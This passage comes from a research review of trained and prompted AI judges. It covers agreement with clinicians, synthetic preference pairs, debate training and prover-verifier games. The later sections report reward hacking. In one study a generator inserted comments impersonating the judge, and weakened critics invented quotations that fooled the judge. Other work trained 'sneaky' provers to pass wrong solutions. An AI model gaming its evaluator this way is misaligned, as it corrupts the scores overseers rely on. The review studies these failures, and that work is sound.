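| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Which is more faithful to the method's output? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

On the first two questions, GPT-4o and the specialists preferred the same method overall. On the third, the specialists had no overall preference, so there was none for GPT-4o to match. On individual patients, GPT-4o agreed with the specialists no more than expected by chance, and the specialists hardly agreed with each other.

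Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to ties. One specialist called a tie on 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons and another on none. They also report that when two specialists both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But each specialist favoured the concept-based explanations so often overall that they would have agreed about 64% of the time even if their choices on individual patients were unrelated. The specialists therefore shared a general preference for concept-based explanations but agreed little more than chance would predict about which patients those explanations suited.

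The shared preference is also weak evidence that GPT-4o can rank methods. There were only two methods, so choosing at random would match the specialists' preference on both questions a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's preference also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the concepts, its preference for the concept-based explanations on the first question shrank from 33–15 to 24–23. They did not repeat this test with the specialists.

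### Where prompted judges match physicians, and where they don't

Prompted judges agree with physicians best when the task is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. Their majority had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians on one set of summaries and 0.75 on another. A single physician had a kappa of 0.67 on the first set. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge's ratings of answers to questions about eye conditions with those of a senior ophthalmologist. Kappa was 0.79 for both accuracy and empathy, higher than between the ophthalmologist and a junior doctor. For completeness, which requires a view of what the answer should have contained, kappa was 0.44, below the 0.57 between the two doctors.

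Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, found similar differences when they used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to judge second opinions on difficult cases. Six physicians supplied reference ratings from 0 to 3 on each criterion. The researchers used these ratings to search for a better short instruction for each criterion, without changing the judge's weights. On cases not used in the search, the average error fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual accuracy and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the treatment plan, but rose slightly for safety, from 1.00 to 1.07.

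For the quality of the final conclusion, the error stayed at 1.67 points. Answering 1.5 every time would have kept the error to at most 1.5 points, although the reported error may include penalties for missing scores. The errors are also uncertain. They are all multiples of 1/27 or 1/18, which suggests that the researchers tested most criteria on only nine or six physician ratings, with three runs of the judge.

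Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some criteria. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which appears to be the same study, reports that the odds of a higher rating were about a third as large with GPT-5 as with a human evaluator, and nearly six times as large with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude came closest, at 0.88 times the human odds, but the uncertainty was too large for the researchers to call it equivalent. Combining judges helped only a little.

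Adding more judges does not correct a bias they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges and two clinicians decided whether responses to 50 questions dealt properly with missing information. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the responses, and each judge approved 14 to 32 percentage points more. A vote among the four judges would also have been too lenient. The difference was smaller when the judges were compared with the more lenient clinician.

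How well a judge appears to perform can depend on which human judgements it is compared with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of models agreed more closely with the original expert panels than a second human panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases.

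The judges named in these clinical studies are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may match physicians better. In Han and Kim's comparison, a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse than the older judges, but that comparison used public votes on chatbot responses. Better models also cannot remove disagreement among experts. When specialists agree as little as the four in Yeo and colleagues' study did, no judge can match all of them on single cases, and researchers can test only whether it recovers the preferences the specialists share.

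## Judges trained on machine-made comparisons

Researchers can also train a judge directly on verdicts, so that it learns to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. People normally supply the correct verdicts, which is expensive. To avoid this, researchers can produce one response in each pair in a way that should give it a flaw, so that they know the right verdict before anyone reads the pair. The medical LLM-trained judge needed exam answers to train on, but this method can work without an answer key.

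### How the Self-Taught Evaluator learns

In August 2024, a team at Meta used this method to train Llama 3 70B as a judge. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, describe these steps:

1. They took prompts that people had sent to chatbots from a public collection called WildChat. The language model Mixtral sorted the prompts by topic, and the researchers kept 20,582 that call for reasoning.
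2. Mixtral answered each prompt. This answer became the better response.
3. Mixtral then altered the prompt so that it was closely related but had a different meaning, and wrote a good answer to the altered prompt. This became the worse response, because it answers a question the user didn't ask.
4. A model read the original prompt with both responses in random order and wrote 15 judgements, each with its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers kept one judgement with the right verdict, or dropped the pair if there was none.
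5. They trained Llama 3 to write the judgements they had kept.
6. They repeated steps 4 and 5 for five rounds. Mixtral wrote the judgements in the first round, and the newest judge wrote them in each later one. Training always restarted from the original Llama 3.

The exam question about the man with symptoms after stomach surgery shows how this could work for arguments. A model could change the question from how doctors should first manage the condition to what they should try if diet doesn't help. A good answer to the new question would argue for the drug octreotide. That argument could be fluent and medically sound but would be the wrong answer to the original question.

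Some pairs will have the wrong label, because the "better" response is poor or the "worse" one still suits the original prompt. Step 4 removes few of these. Even if the model disagrees with a wrong label in nine judgements out of ten, the chance that at least one of its 15 judgements matches the label is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or about 79%. If one does, the pair stays in the training data with a justification for the wrong verdict.

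Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting model must already be reasonably aligned with human preferences. Some human judgement therefore enters the training through that model, even though no person labels the pairs.

### Scores before and after training

The main test was RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in four categories. For comparison, the researchers trained judges on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

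| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3 70B) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human-labelled pairs, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
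| Human-labelled pairs, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Human labels gave better results than synthetic pairs after one round, but synthetic pairs were slightly ahead after four. Although all the synthetic pairs used prompts that called for reasoning, the Reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points in five rounds, while Chat Hard rose by 25. This could be because the researchers made pairs in which the worse response answers the wrong question. Its reasoning may still be sound, so the pairs provide little training in finding faulty reasoning.

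The gains were smaller when people decided which response was better. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human verdicts, agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and GPT-4 reached 79.1%. On HelpSteer2's validation set, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### EvalPlanner and J1

Meta later trained two more judges on the same pairs. For one of them, EvalPlanner, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used 17,588 of the WildChat pairs and added 4,141 made from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known solutions. As they describe in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Mixtral solved each problem several times, and a solution with the right final answer was paired as the better response with one that had a wrong answer. Unlike the WildChat pairs, these need an answer key. EvalPlanner first writes a plan for evaluating responses to the prompt and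 then follows it.

J1, from May 2025, uses EvalPlanner's training pairs but a different training method. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, give the totals as 17,000 WildChat and 5,000 MATH pairs, so they apparently rounded the second figure up. They used reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several judgements of the same pair and training makes the successful ones more likely. A judgement earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. In the usual form of their algorithm, GRPO, the weight of judgement $i$ is

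$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all judgements of that pair. If six of eight judgements are right, each right one gets a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch to reduce the judge's preference for whichever response comes first. They also tried a stricter reward, which the judge receives only if it is right in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first response averages 0.5 under the ordinary reward but 0 under the stricter one, where random guessing averages 0.25.

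With the stricter reward, the small version of J1 (8 billion parameters) reversed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs, down from 36.8%, when the researchers swapped the responses on a test with known answers. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. However, J1's main published scores, for both the small and large versions, match those of the judges trained without this reward.

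The researchers also used the same pairs to train a judge that reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It earned a reward when the better response got the higher score. The small version put 53.8% of pairs in the right order and scored 9.4% as ties. A judge of this kind would suit ranking arguments from many sources, because each argument needs only one score.

The next table compares the large judges with Llama 3.3 70B, the model they started from. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts. For JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders.

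| Test | What makes a response better | Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Chatbot Arena users preferred it | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | It passes a test with a known result | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| JudgeBench | It is correct, on hard questions | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| RM-Bench | It avoids a subtle error, whatever its style | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
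| FollowBenchEval | It meets every constraint in the prompt | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | Varies by category | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

Training helped with everything except predicting people's votes in PPE Preference. With 10,200 pairs, the standard error is about half a point, and neither judge clearly differs from the untrained model. There may have been little room to improve, since users disagree with one another and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. The small J1 improved from 56.4% to 60.3%, but it started from a weaker model.

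These tests all use general responses, such as chat replies, code and solutions to problems, and none specifically tests whether a judge can rank arguments.

### Valid and novel conclusions

Heinisch, Plenz and colleagues (2022) came closer to judging arguments in *Data Augmentation for Improving the Prediction of Validity and Novelty*, which describes their entry in a competition at that year's Workshop on Argument Mining. They trained an encoder to evaluate the conclusion of a short argument. A conclusion is valid if the premise justifies it, and novel if it adds something related that the premise doesn't contain. Only 4% of their 750 human-labelled training examples were novel but not valid.

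The researchers made more examples by altering these. Negating a valid conclusion should make it invalid, and adding a paraphrase of the conclusion to the premise makes the conclusion no longer novel. Unlike the judges above, the encoder labels one argument at a time, but the way its synthetic examples were made also determines their labels.

The researchers measured success with F1, which is high only if the encoder finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. They averaged F1 over the four combinations of valid or not and novel or not. This average rose from 23.2 to 38.3 when synthetic examples balanced the classes, while random labels scored 24.5. All of the gain was in novelty, where F1 rose from 36.1 to 66.2. For validity, which is closer to whether an argument is sound, F1 fell from 61.5 to 57.2.

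In the same setup, average F1 rose from 36.4 with 1,000 synthetic training examples to 38.0 with 10,000, then fell to 29.4 with 100,000.

In one test case, the premise is that year-round schools are not cost-effective unless they have far more students than usual. All four versions of the encoder that the researchers examined accepted the conclusion that such schools "are not cost-effective for large schools", which contradicts the premise. The encoder had not learned to follow the logic, though it had evidently not learned to reject every conclusion containing "not" either.

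### Comparing a judge with experts

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic training with expert ratings on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, POLLUX, covers Russian-language tasks from journalism to programming. Experts spent 24,447 hours rating seven models' responses on detailed criteria, which cost about $262,000.

Repeating this work to get training data would have cost about as much again, so the researchers used models instead. Three models wrote the prompts, of which 26,000 remained after filtering, and 15 others answered them. The researchers then prompted DeepSeek-R1 to score the answers on the same kinds of criteria, and trained two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores and reasons. None of the answers were deliberately made worse.

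The researchers kept seven kinds of task out of the training data, including literary writing and recommendations. They tested the judges on these tasks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Correlation with experts on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.647 |
| POLLUX, 32 billion parameters | 0.627 |
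| POLLUX, 7 billion parameters | 0.619 |
| M-Prometheus, 14 billion parameters | 0.019 |

The trained judges were nearly as close to the experts as DeepSeek-R1 and are much cheaper to run. Both were slightly closer than DeepSeek-R1 on the answers of one model, Llama 3.1 405B, but neither surpassed it overall, which is to be expected of judges that learn from its scores. The comparison leaves out the two models as they were before training, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement with the experts came from training.

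### Quality, or the marks of the construction?

The main objection to this method is that a judge trained on constructed pairs may learn to recognize how researchers made the worse text instead of what makes a text good. Suppose researchers make the worse argument by inserting one false sentence into a copy of the better one. The judge can then look for the sentence that differs and ignore the rest of the argument. It would do well on similar pairs but might be little help with two arguments that different models wrote independently.

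*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing judges that is designed to prevent such shortcuts. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and in one of them the assistant makes a single mistake. The researchers generate the conversations separately, so the judge can't just compare two versions of one text. They also give the assistant in the better conversation the same opportunity to make the mistake. For example, if the assistant in the worse conversation invents an answer to a question that the document doesn't cover, the user in the better one also asks such a question, but the assistant admits that it can't answer. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the mistake and names the type of mistake.

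The Self-Taught Evaluator's scores offer some support for the objection. Its largest gain was in Chat Hard, where most of the pairs come from LLMBar. Many of LLMBar's worse responses answer a related but different instruction, so they resemble the training pairs. On JudgeBench, where the worse responses contain errors of knowledge or reasoning, Saha and colleagues found that the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3% and plain Llama 3.1 70B 50.3%. The difference is only seven pairs, but there is no sign of improvement.

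Other results are hard to explain by shortcuts alone. When Wang and colleagues made pairs in the same way from coding prompts, the Chat Hard score fell slightly, from 58.9% to 55.9%, so similar construction was not enough to raise it. Pairs made from school mathematics problems raised the Safety score from 69.2% to 79.4%, although they contain nothing about safety. Saha and colleagues raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 90.5% by training on mathematics alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 73.6%, compared with 64.9% for plain Llama 3.1 70B.

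The results suggest that training on constructed pairs improves both a model's general ability to compare responses and its ability to find the particular flaw in those pairs. J1 and EvalPlanner did better on JudgeBench after training on pairs with wrong mathematical answers, which fits this explanation, though their training methods also differed from the Self-Taught Evaluator's. A judge of medical arguments would therefore need pairs with the flaws that matter in medicine, such as ignoring a test result or citing evidence that doesn't support the diagnosis.

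How the flaw is made also matters. When Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for a bad response, the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained on answers to altered prompts. The score may be lower because intentionally bad answers are too easy to spot.

Researchers could test whether a model can learn to identify the worse response from the text alone, without seeing the prompt. In the Self-Taught Evaluator's pairs, one response is meant to be a good answer to the original prompt and the other to an altered version, so this model should do little better than chance. If it did much better, researchers could use each pair twice, once with each prompt. Switching the prompt reverses the right verdict, so each response would be the better one once and the worse one once, and clues in the text alone would no longer help the judge.

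### Are the constructed labels correct?

Tang and colleagues checked the labels in RankJudge by examining a random 120 of 703 conversation pairs by hand. They found that 17 (14%) were ambiguous or wrong, for example because the worse conversation contained more than one mistake. The pairs had already passed automatic checks by GPT-5.5, the model that wrote them. The problems were concentrated in the pairs that judges found hardest, so the researchers removed the hardest 5% from the benchmark.

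They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on equal numbers of pairs from three levels of difficulty. Training on the easiest 60% gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest 20%. The researchers take this as further evidence that the hardest pairs have more wrong labels, but hard pairs might also teach a small model less even when their labels are correct. The test may also have favoured the easier training pairs, because it used only pairs that had passed the human check, which were easier on average.

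Another experiment shows that the model that writes the pairs can affect the ranking of judges. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on the pairs it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed (Kendall's tau = 0.906). A model may recognize its own writing, or it may agree with itself about what counts as a mistake. In either case, a judge trained on one model's pairs could learn that model's habits, so generator shift is a concern here too.

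### Synthetic and human comparisons at equal cost

Synthetic pairs cost so much less than human-labelled ones that comparing equal numbers of each can be misleading. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal budgets. They trained models to write helpful replies and summaries, not to judge them, and a language model chose the better response in each synthetic pair, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges trained on constructed pairs.

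They estimated the cost of a human comparison at $1.30. A synthetic one cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. A budget of $400 therefore bought 307 human comparisons or about 39,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Hiring experts would widen the price gap. Even the general annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' study cost about $5 per comparison.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, and adding more helped little or even did harm. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, it was still behind at that price. Splitting the budget between the two generally worked less well than spending it all on the better one.

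The source of the human data also mattered. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores performed worse than they had before training, while those trained on comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines did much better.

These results could be biased towards synthetic data, because a language model also decided which trained model wrote better responses. On a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, that judge agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out that the judge modestly prefers the kind of text that other language models favour. Banerjee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write all the synthetic data, and note that a stronger model might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

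## Judges of model-written debates

None of the generators discussed so far was trained against the judge that scored it. But developers do train generators on judges' scores, and a generator can then raise its score either by arguing better or by reward hacking, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. If one copy makes a false claim, the other can gain by exposing it.

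### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win such debates. Their proxy task used only the hard questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as most tempting.

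The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read only their speeches and the passages they quoted. In one debate, the question was why a family is travelling together. One debater quoted a character's plans for a community with many children as evidence that the family are missionaries. The other quoted the grandfather's remark that he had made a hundred million dollars.

Each debater first wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge named the answer it thought correct and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

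This design avoids a weakness of the medical exam task, where a generator could rank higher just by choosing the right option more often. Here the researchers assigned the answers, and they had each model debate a copy of itself to measure the judge's accuracy.

### Training the judge on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using transcripts from two earlier studies, led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan. The transcripts covered 851 debates and 760 consultancies, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The speakers were people or GPT-4 models.

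The researchers trained the judge to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence rather than the correct answers. They estimate that about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. For the consultancies from Khan's study, they kept only the first round of speeches but used the verdict given at the end of the third, so some labels depend on text the trained judge never saw. Because it learned from human verdicts, this judge needed far more human judgement than the medical ones, which learned from an answer key.

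The fine-tuning was meant to correct two problems with the original GPT-4 Turbo. It was overconfident, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time although they were right only half the time. After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate on held-out transcripts and better calibrated, meaning its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right.

### Training the debaters to win

The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B. They were first trained to imitate 2,574 speeches from the same two earlier studies, then trained by debating copies of themselves on 1,252 questions. In each training debate, one debater wrote two versions of every speech, and the debate continued separately from each version. With two turns, this produced four complete debates and three pairs of alternative speeches. The judge scored all four debates, and each opening speech received the average score of the two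 debates that contained it.

The researchers then trained the debater to prefer the better speech in each pair. The usual method, direct preference optimization, considers only which speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues also took into account how much better it was, using a form of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{speech 0 is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C_0 - C_1)}}$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and $k$ is 7. If the confidence is 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the debater should prefer the first with about 80% probability. If the two values are 0.61 and 0.60, the target probability is about 52%, and the debater learns almost nothing from the pair.

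Under this reward, a debater gains as much by persuading the judge of a wrong answer as of a right one. After two rounds of training, the debaters' estimated win rate against an average version rose from 31% to 67%.

### What helped the judge

The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts, a gain of about 17 of the 433 test questions. The reported p-value is below one in a million. One right-or-wrong verdict per question could not produce a value that low, even if all 17 changes favoured the trained debaters, so the significance test must have used more data, perhaps from intermediate versions of the debaters.

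To find out why debate helps, the researchers compared it with three kinds of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, averaged over versions of the debaters or consultants. The easier questions are the 66% on which the imitation-trained debater chose the correct answer when it could pick a side.

| Condition | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
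| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

The increase from 68% to 72% comes from considering the evidence for both answers, which also corrects for a judge's tendency to believe or disbelieve whoever is speaking. The further increase to 75% comes from reading the two sides together, which lets the judge compare them.

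The last two points are harder to explain. Unlike the consultants, the debaters could answer each other, but they had also trained against an opponent rather than alone. The replies probably contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate in debates with only one turn. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic also left the quality of the verdicts essentially unchanged. Most of debate's advantage over double consultancy was on the harder questions.

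### Why a more persuasive consultant didn't help

Consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. Some simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let $a$ be the share of right consultants the judge believes, and $b$ the share of wrong ones. With equal numbers of both,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

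If accuracy stays at 68%, a win rate of 36% means that the judge believes 54% of right consultants and 18% of wrong ones. At a win rate of 50%, the judge believes 68% of right consultants and 32% of wrong ones. Both shares rise by 14 percentage points, so the consultant is more convincing but the judge is no more accurate.

The consultants' speeches also got worse. The final version quoted 70% fewer words from the story than the first, though this drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its opening. The fully trained debaters, by contrast, quoted 96% more than their first version.

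### A robust judge or more informative arguments?

The judge never trained on transcripts from these debaters, and its weights stayed fixed while the debaters changed. Its higher accuracy is therefore encouraging for using trained judges on new generators. But it could mean that the judge is hard to mislead with bad arguments, or only that the later debates contained more useful information.

The results mostly support the second explanation. Since the judge can't read the story, extra quotations give it information that would help almost any reader. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge also correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the trained judge, so what they learned was not specific to the judge they trained against. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

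The debaters were also somewhat familiar to the judge, because they had learned to debate from the same two collections of transcripts. An 8-billion-parameter model with two rounds of practice may not be capable enough to find the judge's weaknesses.

Debate between two copies of the same model can also hide such blind spots. If the judge marks down that model's style, both sides lose equally. A consultant argues alone, so nothing offsets the penalty. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge gave low scores to the early consultants because it had been trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4. Similarly, a trick that works for either answer helps both debaters, so the judge's accuracy may not fall even though the trick sways its decisions.

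Skill affected the verdict in matches between unequal debaters. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so a judge that was always certain of the right answer would have scored every question as a tie. Instead, the fully trained debater beat the imitation-trained one 82.5% of the time. A direct test of robustness would measure how often the judge is right when a strong debater defends the wrong answer against a weak debater defending the right one. Researchers could test whether the arguments had improved by asking people who hadn't read the stories to judge early and late debates.

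### Retraining the judge as the generator learns to deceive

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, retrained the judge repeatedly as the generator changed. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and called the generator a prover and the judge a verifier. In the main experiment, the judge's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the generator's.

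Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the judge to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train the generator to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the judge, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. They add the new solutions to the judge's training data and start the next round with both models' original weights.

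The answer key determines which solutions are correct, so the judge needs no human verdicts. The incorrect solutions come from a model that is learning to fool the current judge, unlike the flawed texts in constructed pairs.

The judge became harder to fool, as new sneaky generators needed more and more training to find incorrect solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Against a judge a hundredth of the generator's size, none succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. But training was unstable with a judge a ten-thousandth of the generator's size, and a judge as large as the generator did not become more robust.

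In the first round, a very small model could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart almost perfectly, so the judge could have taken a shortcut by recognizing the style of the sneaky ones. By the last round, the small model's accuracy was close to chance, so the judge could no longer rely on such clues. With a different reward, which put correctness before persuasiveness, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart and the judge's robustness did not improve consistently.

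### Did people find the solutions easier to check?

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to decide within 45 seconds whether a solution was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and never learned whether a judgement was right.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful generator's solutions. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions from the generator before training, although it now solved many more problems. A generator trained only to get answers right solved even more, but people were clearly slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. Training against a small judge therefore kept solutions readable as the generator improved, but the generator solved fewer problems than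 it would have if trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at 60% of problems solved instead of 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The evidence for this is much weaker, because it comes from a pilot with only ten people. The participants worked through the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have made them better. The researchers call the design flawed.

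The main experiment is still evidence that a judge trained without human verdicts can lead generators to write text that people find easier to check. It doesn't test whether the judge would rank several good solutions as people would. It also uses school mathematics problems, which have a single correct number that a medical explanation often lacks.

### Later studies

No later study appears to have both trained a judge in this way and checked the results with people. Kim and Lee came close by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a judge could check them, retraining the judge each round. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original solver and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. Because they ran no human study, the claim that the rewritten solutions are easier to check rests on the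 judge's training and the researchers' own reading of examples.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed, as Arnesen and colleagues did, but trained a much stronger generator against it. The generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Flash Lite judged its solutions. When the generator trained alone, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The generator's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without.

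The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the judge, critics made up quotations and the judge often believed them, but letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable. Replies may therefore matter more with a weak judge than Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest.

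Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one. The generator learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparing texts side by side is evidently not enough to protect a judge. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that judges without a reference answer can be exploited in this way even if researchers only select the best-scoring of several answers, without any training.

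*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A team could test both conditions on a sample with known answers before relying on a debate judge for a new task.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between model and human judges. Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained to win debates, wrote debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when a single consultant argued with them. The model judges also had no special training. GPT-5.2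 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

These figures don't show that people judge debates better than models do. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left them much room to improve. The two models already knew most of the answers. The human percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for which the standard error is about 5 points. Even after reading a debate, people were not clearly more accurate than chance.

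## What happens when a trained judge meets new generators

Arnesen and colleagues kept their debate judge fixed while training changed the debaters. Users of a trained judge face a more common version of this problem, because companies keep releasing new models. Generator shift occurs when a judge evaluates texts from different models than those that wrote its training texts. This could make the judge less accurate or bias it towards familiar models. Singh and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy most directly, using judges that choose between a right and a wrong answer.

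### The shelf-life experiment

The questions came from two datasets with known answers. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine open-weight generators, released between June 2024 and March 2025, answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four weak generators were right 17 to 26% of the time and the five strong ones 42 to 50%.

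Each test item paired a right and a wrong response to the same question, both from the same generator. A judge therefore couldn't use differences in style between models to pick the right response. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, so only the responses differed.

Singh and colleagues built judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They trained one version of each on responses from three weak generators and another on responses from three strong ones, always leaving out the model the judge was built from. GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each training pair, and the answer key showed which had the right verdict. The researchers then used three training methods:

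- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the judge learns to imitate the correct judgements.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO): the judge learns to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones.
- SFT+DPO: the judge learns from both objectives at once.

The metric is consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right response in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

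### Five differences between accuracies

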